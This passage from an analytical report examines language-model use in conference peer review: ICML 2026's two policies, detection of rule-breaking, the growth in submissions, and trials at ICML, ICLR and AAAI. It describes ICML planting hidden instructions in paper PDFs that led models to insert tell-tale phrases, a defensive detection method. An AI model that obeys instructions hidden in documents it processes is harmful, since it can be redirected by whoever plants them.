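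### ICML 2026's two policies

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025, then replaced the ban with two policies for 2026. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains the change. The organisers had surveyed past reviewers, and although few replied (150 of 1,100 in one survey and 74 of 500 in another), the replies were divided. In the smaller survey, about 40% strongly preferred to review under a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred some help from models. About 40% also said they would struggle without help with writing and might stop reviewing. The organisers concluded that any single rule would alienate a large part of the community.

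The conservative policy bans all use of language models except in tools such as web search and grammar checkers. Under the permissive policy, reviewers may upload the paper to a service for help with understanding it or polishing their own text, if the service does not train on the paper and limits how long it keeps the data. They may not ask a model for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, for points or an outline for the review, or for questions to the authors.

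Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. Those who insisted on it and also served as reviewers had to be willing to follow it themselves. Of the reviewers ICML asked, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one and 49.9% accepted either. ICML placed 63% of all reviewers under the conservative policy, but nobody who had asked for the permissive one. The organisers hoped that people who had agreed to the ban would be more likely to obey it.

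### Why estimates of rule-breaking differ

Kim and colleagues report three measures of how many reviewers used a language model. ICML hid instructions in the PDFs telling a model to include two particular phrases in its output, then searched the reviews for those phrases. Kim and colleagues also surveyed reviewers after the conference and ran a sample of reviews through Pangram. The Pangram figures in the table come from 500 reviews under each policy, all by reviewers who had agreed to follow either policy and whom ICML then assigned to one at random.

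| Measure | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that contained the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported using a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Sampled reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the 1.5% figure represents 795 reviews by 506 people. It is a minimum, because the hidden phrases appear in a review only if the reviewer uploads the PDF, the model follows the instructions and the reviewer leaves the phrases in. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time, so correcting for the failures would raise the figure only to about 2%. The figure misses a far larger group of reviewers, who used a model in some way other than uploading the paper and pasting in the result.

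The permissive column shows how large that omission is. Those reviewers could upload papers openly, and almost all who answered the survey had used a model, yet ICML found the phrases in only 2.9% of their reviews. If the method caught the same small fraction of users under the ban, 1.5% would mean almost half of the reviewers used a model. This estimate is very rough. Reviewers who break a ban may take more care to hide it, which would make the true share higher, or they may be unusually careless, which would make it lower.

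The survey's 22.5% is the share of reviewers who used a model for any of their five or six papers, including in ways that leave no trace in the text, such as asking it to explain a theorem. It should therefore be higher than Pangram's figure, but it is less than half as high. Many rule-breakers probably did not answer the survey or did not admit to using a model. Only about 7% of reviewers took part, and Kim and colleagues had excluded those whom ICML had already caught. The best-rated reviewers were also overrepresented, although correcting for this raised the figure only to 23.3%.

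Pangram's figure could be too high because it includes every review that the program classed as mixed. The ban allowed grammar checkers, and some of these now rewrite whole sentences. The clean result on reviews from 2022 does not rule out this problem, since few reviewers then had tools that could do this. The share of reviewers who broke the ban is probably well above 22.5%, but we can't say how far above without knowing how many mixed reviews came from permitted tools.

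The ban changed reviewers' behavior, but by less than their own reports suggest. Random assignment to it raised the share of human-written reviews from 35.4% to 48.2%. Even among reviewers who had asked for the conservative policy, Pangram classed only 59% of reviews as human-written.

In the survey, people who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Some said they were so overwhelmed by reviews that they came to "rely more heavily on LLM assistance than intended." If that is a common reason, the growth in submissions has caused part of the growth in AI-assisted reviews.

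### Whether AI caused the growth in submissions

Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Submissions to ICLR rose 68% in one year, from 11,603 for the 2025 conference to 19,525 for 2026 (ICLR, 2026). The next rise seems to have been much larger. The computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) gives an unofficial figure of 60,000 submissions to ICLR 2027, and shared a post in which Denny Zhou, an AI researcher, reports that these submissions outnumber those of all previous years combined.

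AI cannot be the only cause of the growth in submissions. ICLR's chairs, explaining the 2027 submission rules, point out that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could do much research. They also mention the many newcomers to the field and the competition for jobs, which pushes established researchers to publish more as well. Submissions grew less at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, where they about doubled between 2023 and 2026, from 3,182 to 6,730. Researchers there can use the same language models, so much of the difference in growth is probably due to the popularity of machine learning, although machine learning research may also be easier to automate.

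The chairs attribute much of the recent rise to papers without any author qualified to review, but these can explain only part of the growth to 2026. They made up about 20% of that year's submissions, or some 3,900, while total submissions rose by 7,922. Even if there had been none the year before, at least half of the increase must have come from papers with a qualified author. The chairs expected the share of papers without one to be much higher in 2027.

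Pangram's count gives another rough check on how many extra papers AI led to. If 9% of ICLR 2026 papers were more than half AI text, that is about 1,750 papers, equal to 22% of the increase in submissions. The true number could be higher, because AI can speed up coding, experiments and literature searches without showing up in the text. It could also be lower, because some people who submitted those 1,750 papers would have submitted something without AI.

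The same difficulty affects the strongest claim about AI's role, which comes from *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues report that the journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. They attribute nearly all the growth to AI, because the number of submissions with little or no AI text fell, while the number with more AI text rose by enough to account for the whole increase. But when authors who would have submitted anyway start writing with AI, their papers also move from the first group to the second, so we can't tell from these changes how many papers would not exist without AI.

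The period that Gartenberg and colleagues call "before ChatGPT" includes almost a full year after its release. If AI had already increased submissions in 2023, the 42% rise understates its effect. But they also say that submissions were climbing before ChatGPT, so some of the rise might have happened without it.

Kusumegi and colleagues compared individual authors on three large servers for preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. They found that authors who adopted AI posted 36% more preprints up to June 2024 than those who did not, according to Gartenberg and colleagues. This comparison comes closer to showing whether AI increases output, but ambitious authors may both adopt new tools early and write more papers.

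### Testing the effect of publication counts

If universities' habit of counting publications is the deeper cause, as several critics believe, AI should have increased submissions most where counts matter most. Gartenberg and colleagues test this with a list of 24 leading management journals, including their own, that the University of Texas at Dallas has used to rank business schools since 2005. They call a school a "responder" if its yearly output in these journals rose by more than the median from 1990–2004 to 2005–2020. They pair each of 48 responders with a non-responder that had published about as much before 2005.

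Their model predicts the number of papers that school *s* submits in month *t*:

*Y*_st = α_s + γ_t + β (responder_s × after ChatGPT_t) + ε_st

The term α_s (unrelated to the α in the word-count method) accounts for fixed differences between schools, and γ_t accounts for anything that affects all schools in a given month. β is then how much more the responder schools changed after ChatGPT than the other schools did.

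| Abstract's AI score | Extra submissions per responder school per month |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | −0.005 |
| 15–30% | 0.060 |
| 30–70% | 0.032 |
| Above 70% | 0.014 |
| All submissions | 0.101 |

Responder schools submitted more papers, and all the extra papers were in the groups with more AI text, as we would expect if publication counts encourage people to use AI to produce more papers. The effect is small, however. An extra 0.101 papers a month per school is 1.2 a year, or about 58 a year for all 48 schools, at a journal that has received roughly 1,450 a year since ChatGPT's release. The other schools count publications too, so the comparison measures only the effect of stronger incentives over weaker ones, and the total effect may be larger.

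The result could also reflect schools' growth. A school whose output rose after 2005 may have been expanding, and if it still is, it would send more papers, and more and more of them would contain AI text, as is happening everywhere. Gartenberg and colleagues tried to address one version of this problem by leaving out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, where the number of researchers has grown fastest. The estimate fell from 0.101 to 0.067 and became less certain, and the effect on papers with scores above 70% was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The team describes its measure of incentives as noisy and asks for more rigorous work.

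The evidence suggests that AI sped up growth in submissions that was already under way. The case for a large effect is strongest for the past year. Submissions apparently tripled between ICLR 2026 and ICLR 2027, even though the conference had introduced limits on how many papers an author could submit, and the number of researchers can hardly have tripled in that time.

### Whether reviewer load explains AI-assisted reviews

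From 2025 to 2026, ICLR's reviewers increased by 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674, while submissions grew by 68%. Papers per reviewer therefore rose from 0.63 to 0.90, although ICLR nearly doubled its area chairs, from 823 to 1,634. The researcher argues in a blog post on ICLR that overload had been damaging reviews for years before language models, and that rushed reviewers are the most likely to paste a paper into a model and copy out the answer.

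Other venues recruited reviewers faster than submissions grew. Verma reports that submissions to the AAAI conference roughly doubled for 2026, to nearly 29,000, while its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people, so the number of papers per member must have fallen by about a third. Tripling the committee in one year probably meant accepting many inexperienced reviewers, so the growth in submissions may have reduced the expertise behind each review rather than increased each person's workload.

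*Organization Science* also expanded, from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. The share of its reviews with noticeable AI text rose from almost none to more than 30%, even though the journal kept the number of papers per reviewer roughly steady. Workload may still explain why some reviewers turned to a model, but the journal's records cannot show whether they were doing more reviews elsewhere or used a model simply because it was quick and easy.

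## Trials of language models in live peer review

Counts of AI-generated text can't show how language models affect reviews, because reviewers who use them may differ in other ways from those who don't. Organisers can avoid this problem by assigning reviewers or papers to groups at random, as ICML did in 2026 with its two policies for reviewers and ICLR did for its 2025 conference with automated feedback on reviews. The AAAI conference for 2026 had a model review every paper, so it had no papers without an AI review for comparison.

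### The ICML 2026 trial

For 16,877 main-track papers, authors accepted ICML's permissive policy, which let reviewers use a language model to understand a paper and polish their own text. Kim and colleagues switched a random tenth of these papers to the conservative policy, which banned models.

| | Switched to conservative policy | Left under permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
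| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Mean quality rating by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The differences in acceptance, score and confidence are small enough to be due to chance. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. The team rescaled the chairs' 0-to-6 ratings to allow for some chairs being more generous than others.

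This comparison understates the contrast between the policies, because papers under the conservative policy had only reviewers who were bound by the ban, while papers under the permissive policy could have reviewers under either policy. Kim and colleagues therefore also randomised reviewers who had agreed to follow either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. They put 1,008 under the conservative policy and 912 under the permissive policy. For 940 papers, at least one review came from each group, so the team could compare reviews of the same paper.

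Reviewers under the permissive policy scored these papers 0.002 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071. They were no more confident, and their reviews were 199 characters longer. Area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

Reviewers who use models report larger benefits than the trial found. In the survey after the review process, 76.2% of them said that a model had improved their reviews, and 57.2% said that it had made them more confident in their evaluations. The trial found no such gain in confidence, but it compared reviewers who were allowed to use a model with reviewers who were not, and many in both groups behaved the same way.

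### The effect of a rule and the effect of use

The choice between the two policies made almost no difference to average scores or acceptance, which is useful for an organiser who has to choose between them. The results are less informative about the effect of using a model, because many reviewers used one despite the ban and others did not use one when allowed to. Pangram, the AI-text detector, classed 48.2% of the randomised reviewers' reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 35.4% under the permissive policy, so the rule changed the share of reviews with AI text by only 12.8 percentage points.

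Out of every 1,000 reviews, about 518 would contain AI text under the ban and 646 under the permissive policy. If the rule affects scores only through the 128 reviews that make up the difference, the average change in those reviews must be about eight times the average change across all 1,000. We can therefore estimate the effect of use by dividing:

effect of use = effect of the rule on scores / effect of the rule on use = 0.002 / 0.128 ≈ 0.02

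Dividing both ends of the interval by 0.128 in the same way gives a range from about −0.52 to 0.55. This comparison therefore cannot rule out that AI use makes a review half a point harsher or kinder on ICML's six-point scale, where one point separates a weak reject from a weak accept. The real uncertainty is greater because Pangram's percentages come from samples of 500 reviews per policy. The true shift in use could be as small as 7 percentage points, which would roughly double the range.

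Comparing papers gives a narrower range. Pangram classed 58.8% of reviews as human-written for the papers that the team switched to the conservative policy and 37.0% for those left under the permissive one, a difference of 21.8 percentage points. From the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference in mean score is about −0.02 to 0.05. Dividing by 0.218 gives an effect of between −0.11 and 0.23 points on a paper's mean score if all its reviews went from human-written to AI-assisted. The same calculation for acceptance gives a range from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 8, and either would be a large change for a paper with a 27% chance of acceptance.

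These calculations depend on several assumptions:

- *The rule affects scores only by changing whether a review contains AI text.* This is doubtful. A reviewer who would secretly polish a few sentences under the ban might upload the whole paper when allowed to. Pangram could class both reviews as AI-assisted, although the reviewer worked very differently.
- *Nobody uses a model because of the ban.* This seems safe.
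- *Pangram correctly identifies reviews with AI text.* It makes mistakes, but if they are equally common under both policies, the true shift in use is larger than the measured one and the range is too wide. For example, if Pangram caught 90% of AI-assisted reviews and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, the shift between the randomised reviewers would be 16 points and the range −0.42 to 0.44.

The answer also depends on what counts as use, because the survey included uses that leave no trace in the text. The share of reviewers who reported any use was 69 points higher under the permissive policy (91.5% against 22.5%). Dividing by 0.69 would limit the effect to about 0.1 points in either direction. But the true gap is probably smaller, since reviewers had reason to hide forbidden use and many respondents had chosen their own policy. The trial is better evidence against a large average effect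 of all uses combined than against a large effect of the uses that leave AI text in a review.

Finally, the estimate applies only to reviewers whose behaviour the rule changed. About 52% of reviews would have contained AI text under either policy, and about 35% under neither. The reviewers most likely to let a model write their whole critique are probably in the first group, which used AI even when it was forbidden. The trial didn't measure how AI affected that group's scores, so it can't rule out a sizeable effect of AI use, especially where a model did the judging.

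### Longer reviews and missing author groups

Reviews written under the permissive policy may have received higher quality ratings partly because they were longer. Kim and colleagues found that an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 higher, and that adjusting for length halved the difference between the policies, from 0.08 to 0.04. They cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which Goldberg and colleagues lengthened reviews without adding useful information, and evaluators rated the longer versions higher. A language model that helps a reviewer write more could therefore raise the review's rating without improving its quality.

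The rating scale could also have the opposite effect. ICML told area chairs to give a 0 to certain reviews, including any that appeared to be fully written by a language model. A chair who suspected AI might give a useful review the lowest rating, which would hide some of the benefit of using a model. Neither problem affects scores or acceptance, but together they make the ratings a weak measure of whether reviews improved. The trial did not measure the reviews' accuracy, which matters more to authors.

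Kim and colleagues do not report results by type of author, so the trial does not show whether either policy helps or harms outsiders. An average effect near zero could hide opposite effects on different groups. If the permissive policy lowered scores by 0.2 points for a fifth of the papers and raised them by 0.05 for the rest, the average would not change. ICML could check this without another trial, because it knows who wrote each paper and assigned the policies at random. For a group that made up a fifth of the papers, the 95% interval for the policy's effect on scores would be only about 0.08 points either side of the estimate.

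In the survey, reviewers with more experience of working in English were more likely to say they had checked a model's output extremely carefully and stood behind every claim in their reviews. This could be because checking a model's English is harder in a second language, or because people differ in how they answer surveys.

### Automated feedback at ICLR 2025

For its 2025 conference, ICLR used a language model to comment on the reviews instead of the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe a program that checked reviews for vague criticism, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The program did not suggest new criticisms of the submission or see the reviewer's scores.

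The program used five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two read the paper and the review and drafted suggestions, a third merged the two lists, a fourth removed errors and trivial points, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. The program then ran automated checks and posted the suggestions about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see them, and the reviewer was free to ignore them. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

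The team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. They selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as controls. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback, 2,692 did not seem to need any, and 829 got none because the suggestions failed the checks.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the controls. This comparison is slightly unfair because the feedback group excludes selected reviews that were already good, while the control group includes such reviews. The 5,031 revised reviews are 22.4% of all those selected, so a safer estimate is that feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points rather than 17, which is still a clear effect for an optional message. The average change was modest, with selected reviews growing by 21 words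 and controls by 7, although reviews revised after feedback grew by 80.

There is less evidence that the feedback made the reviews better. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews from reviewers who had followed most of the suggestions, and did not include any revisions by reviewers in the control group. Second drafts are often better than first drafts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

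Examples in the paper show how the feedback could change reviewers' requests. One reviewer had complained that a method was tested only on image classification. The program suggested asking how the method might be adapted to object detection and segmentation, and the reviewer pasted its questions into the review word for word. Another reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. When the program pointed out that the submission already reported this, the reviewer asked for results on a newer version of Llama with a particular dataset. Authors may find a precise request easier to answer than a vague one, but in the second case the reviewer's oversight led to a request for another experiment.

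Authors' replies to reviewers in the feedback group were 6% longer (855 words against 807), and these reviewers' own replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of greater engagement. It could also mean more work for authors, which a large laboratory can handle more easily than someone working alone.

The effect on decisions is uncertain. ICLR accepted 32.3% of the roughly 7,700 papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the roughly 3,850 with none. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so the feedback could have raised acceptance by as much as 3 points. According to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the organisers wanted to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against papers. They also point out that reviewers who ignored the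 feedback dilute the measured effects. As at ICML, the trial estimates the effect of an offer, and the effect on those who take it up may be larger.

This trial also cannot show whether outsiders gained. To protect privacy, the team did not access or store information that identified authors, so they could not compare types of author.

Reviewers' opinions of the tool were lukewarm. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 people who had received the feedback. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, they rated its relevance at 4.51, its usefulness at 4.24 and its constructiveness at 3.88. Only the relevance rating differed significantly from neutral. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their reviews. Some who made no changes found the suggestions redundant, and one who did revise described the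 changes as "Some language changes, but not my decisions".

The survey respondents were not typical. They had responded to mailing lists, social media posts and flyers, and 56.9% said they had revised a review, more than twice the rate in the trial. If these more willing reviewers were lukewarm, the others may have liked the tool even less. The survey still helps explain why the feedback could change the wording of many reviews with little sign of an effect on scores.

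### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI in which a model reviewed each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. All the reviews were ready in less than a day and cost under a dollar each, which OpenAI covered by donating access to its models. Each paper also had at least two human reviewers. The AI reviews were clearly labeled and gave no score or recommendation.

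The team found that simply asking a model for a review gave poor results, so they divided the work into stages. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined the paper's main argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then wrote a draft review, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. The team checked 100 of the finished reviews for invented references, a common fault of language models. Only one of the 1,356 references was wrong, and it gave the wrong venue for a real paper.

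Committee members could read the AI review when deciding which papers would advance to a second phase. Authors could reply only if their paper advanced, so an error in the AI review might have contributed to an early rejection before they had a chance to correct it.

Nobody can say how often this happened, because every paper had an AI review, so there was no control group. The closest evidence is a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, each about a single review. Among reviewers and other committee members who answered about an AI review, 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. If these answers were typical and independent, at least one of two human reviewers would have changed their view on about a quarter of the papers. The survey had no question about whether such changes were for the better.

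Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents also rated AI and human reviews on nine qualities, on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored better on six, and their five largest leads were:

| Statement about the review | AI minus human |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
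| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |

Respondents were more inclined to say that AI reviews overemphasised minor issues (a difference of 0.38), contained technical errors (0.22) and made wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The most frequent complaint in written comments was that AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and significance poorly. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

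The comparison is limited because authors returned only 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. Disappointed authors could also have resented the human reviewers' scores, whereas the AI gave no verdict. However, authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough.

The overall averages are also a poor guide to the size of the preference for AI reviews, because Biswas and colleagues pooled authors and committee members. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 0.5, the AI reviews would come out 0.18 points ahead even though nobody preferred them. The mix of respondents can't explain the whole difference, because the team also analysed the two groups separately and found larger differences among authors than among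 committee members.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on known errors. They had a model insert faults into 120 published papers, which gave 783 altered versions. The full system caught 63.9% of the faults, compared with 42.9% when the model wrote a review from a single prompt. It did best on correctness (76.4%) and worst on significance (44.8%), which agrees with the complaints in the survey. The specialised stage had detected 53.2% of the faults in significance, so the system lost some findings when it wrote the final review.

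Human reviewers did not take the AAAI test. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, but the flaw and setting were different. The AAAI test also didn't measure how often the system objected to something correct. A reviewer who objects to everything will catch many faults, but an inexperienced author may not know which objections to ignore.

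AAAI was probably wise to leave out scores. Verma asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers submitted to a 2017 computational linguistics conference that had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers, and GPT-5, the model behind AAAI's system, accepted about two-thirds. Verma used simple prompts, so AAAI's more elaborate system might have been stricter, but a model can evidently find faults in a paper without weighting them correctly.

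The pilot also does not show whether AI reviews can relieve overloaded reviewers. AAAI (2025) listed improving efficiency among its aims when it announced the pilot. But the AI reviews replaced no human ones, so committee members had an additional document to read, and some respondents found the AI reviews too long.

The European Conference on Information Systems (ECIS) plans to add AI reviews in 2027, according to its *FAQ*. These reviews will not include recommendations, and editors will be told to give them less weight than human reviews. At EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, only authors see the AI reviews, and only after they have replied to the human ones. Researchers there are comparing the usefulness and factual accuracy of reviews from different AI tools, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026*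 (2026).

### Randomising access to a model

A trial at NeurIPS 2026 comes closer to testing the effect of using a language model. According to NeurIPS, each volunteer reviewer works without help on some papers, with a model and little guidance on others, and with a model and more structured guidance on the rest. Papers are assigned to these conditions at random, so the organisers can compare the same person's reviews with and without a model. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing how the reviewer worked, and the conference's software records all exchanges between the reviewer and the model.

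No results seem to be available yet. The records should show whether a reviewer asked for an explanation, better wording or a verdict, which neither a detector nor ICML's trial could do. They will not show whether a reviewer who was supposed to work alone used a chatbot outside the conference's software. Only reviewers and authors who agree to take part are included. NeurIPS also replaces all identities with random codes, so comparing outsiders with other authors may again be impossible unless the organisers record some of the authors' characteristics separately.

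## What AI-assisted reviews say and how they score papers

A trial such as ICML's can show the effect of changing a rule, but not how reviews differ when people use a model whatever the rule. Records of past conferences include reviews by those people. ICLR publishes every review and score, including those for rejected papers, so researchers can compare reviews that contain AI text with reviews that don't. But reviewers chose whether to use a model, and those who did may differ from the rest in other ways.

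*The AI Review Lottery* (Latona et al., 2024), an early study, covered all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 submissions to ICLR 2024. It estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted, as *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) recounts. When it paired AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, the AI-assisted review gave the higher score in 53.4% of pairs, close to an even split.

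### Apparent favour towards AI-assisted papers

Sharma and colleagues looked at both sides of the process, to find out whether reviewers who use AI are especially kind to authors who use it. They collected over 125,000 pairs of a paper and a review from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Nearly all the public papers at NeurIPS and ICML are accepted ones, so the main results come from 74,414 pairs at ICLR 2024 and 2025, where reviewers could give a score of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. These were the mean scores:

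| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted papers scored lower with both kinds of reviewer, but they gained more from an AI-assisted review. To allow for differences between research areas, the team fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁*P* + β₂*R* + β₃*PR* + area + ε

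*P* is 1 if the paper is AI-assisted and 0 if not, and *R* is defined the same way for the review. β₂ is the extra score a human-written paper gets from an AI-assisted review, and β₃ is how much larger that extra is for an AI-assisted paper. The estimate of β₃ was 0.376 (95% interval 0.221 to 0.532), almost exactly the difference between 0.63 and 0.25 in the table. Taken at face value, this estimate means that AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers by more than a third of a point.

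However, the regression compares different papers, and the AI-assisted papers that got AI-assisted reviews may have been better than those that got human ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared the average AI-assisted and human review scores within each of the 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind. AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.244 points higher than human reviews did, much as before, but scored AI-assisted papers only 0.340 points higher. The apparent favour toward AI-assisted papers, which is the difference between these two gaps, fell from 0.376 to 0.096 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.058).

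The team then examined how the bonus varied with paper quality. They set aside one random human review of each paper, used its score as a measure of quality, and compared the remaining reviews. Where the set-aside score was 3 or lower, scores in AI-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in human ones. For better papers, the gap shrank to almost zero.

This leniency towards weak papers can by itself make AI-assisted reviews appear to favour AI-assisted papers, because a larger share of those papers were weak. In the test by quality, 173 of 333 AI-assisted papers (52%) were in the lowest group, compared with 2,595 of 9,436 human-written papers (27.5%). If AI-assisted reviews added 0.45 points to every paper in that group and nothing to the others, whoever wrote them, the average bonus would be 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.23 for AI-assisted papers and 0.275 × 0.45 = 0.12 for human-written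 ones. The difference of 0.11 is close to the 0.096 the team observed. Both averages are about 0.1 below the observed bonuses, though, so AI-assisted reviews were probably slightly generous to some better papers too.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general and do not favour AI text. Their evidence is good against a large preference for AI text but weaker against a small one. When they compared reviews of the same paper within each quality group, the extra bonus for AI-assisted papers ranged from −0.09 to 0.37 points and was never statistically significant, but each group contained only 29 to 173 such papers. The regression still showed a preference of about 0.5 points for AI-assisted papers of middling quality. At NeurIPS 2025, where scores run from 1 to 6, the preference was 0.18 points and statistically significant.

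The favour also disappeared when the team looked only at papers that ICLR had accepted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ICLR accepts papers largely on their scores. Most reviewers of an accepted paper must have liked it, which leaves little room for one kind of reviewer to score it more generously than another.

### From scores to acceptances

Latona and colleagues found that even a quarter-point increase in score could affect whether a paper was accepted. They paired papers with similar topics, reviews and scores so that exactly one paper in each pair had an AI-assisted review. Papers with such a review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher, and 4.9 points higher if their scores were borderline.

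Sharma and colleagues' figures imply an effect of similar size. Their model of acceptance at ICLR gives a coefficient of 3.327 for the mean score, so one extra point multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 28 (*e*^3.327). If one of four reviewers adds 0.25 points, the mean rises by about 0.06 and the odds are multiplied by 1.23. A paper with an even chance of acceptance would then have a 55% chance. The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both include ICLR 2024 and neither could control who used a model. The calculation also assumes that borderline papers get the average bonus, whereas Sharma and colleagues found most of the leniency among weak papers.

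Human reviews agreed with ICLR's decision slightly more often than AI-assisted ones (77.7% against 73.8%). This comparison favours human reviews, because area chairs base decisions on the reviews, and people wrote most of them. Among papers that the set-aside reviewer had scored 5, just below the acceptance threshold, 91.6% of the AI-assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision favoured a paper that ICLR rejected.

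By the team's 15% threshold, 49% of area chairs' summaries at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted, compared with 27% of reviews. Papers with an AI-assisted summary were also more likely to be accepted than papers with the same mean and spread of scores but a human-written summary. The coefficient was 0.214, which would raise an even chance of acceptance to about 55%. The published 95% interval, 0.204 to 0.224, is too narrow to be right. With about 19,000 papers, the margin of error in such a model would be at least about 0.06 either way. A realistic interval would probably still exclude zero.

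GPT-4o was stricter than ICLR when Sharma and colleagues had it write summaries on its own. Given the reviews of 230 papers from ICLR 2025, it recommended accepting 44. ICLR had accepted all 44, along with 63 others that the model would have rejected. Area chairs were therefore not simply copying the model's verdict. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chairs may use AI for acceptances, where a summary of the reviews is often enough, and write rejections themselves because these need more careful argument. More lenient chairs may also be the ones who use AI.

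### Scores from a model alone

In an AI-assisted review, a person still chooses the score. To see how a model would score papers on its own, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. It gave nearly all of them between 6 and 7, regardless of quality. The researchers count any score above 5 as a recommendation to accept, so GPT-4o recommended accepting almost every paper.

Compressed scores like these can also be mistaken for favouritism towards AI-assisted papers. If a model gives every paper 6.5, its bonus over human reviewers is 6.5 minus the human score. With the mean human scores in the table above, that bonus is 1.38 points for human-written papers and 2.35 for AI-assisted ones, even though the model gave both groups the same score. GPT-4o's actual bonuses were 1.62 and 2.25.

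At ICLR, reviewers who used AI scored papers much more like human reviewers than like GPT-4o, and their scores followed the quality of the paper. They may have lowered the model's score, asked it to be more critical, or used it only to word an opinion they already had.

The team chose GPT-4o, now an old model, because GPT-5's training data might have included the real reviews. Not all recent models are as lenient. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports how six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, each with a statement that its authors had not used AI. The most generous gave an average of 8.43 and rated 99% of the papers a weak accept or better. Anthropic's Haiku gave an average of 3.95 and rated only 7% that highly, while ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions. Equally good papers could therefore receive very different scores if their reviewers paste them into different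 chatbots.

### Repeating the same review

A single model can also give the same paper different scores. In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland published a study in which models reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%. Scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

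Voss thinks a reviewer who gives a paper 6 one week and 7 the next has failed at the most basic task, but ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. If a model gives its usual score with probability *p* on each run, it will do so ten times in a row with probability *p*¹⁰. Since 0.944¹⁰ is about 0.565, a model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would match GPT-6-Sol's result. The true average rate is probably lower, because some papers are likely to have stable scores and others to be close to a toss-up.

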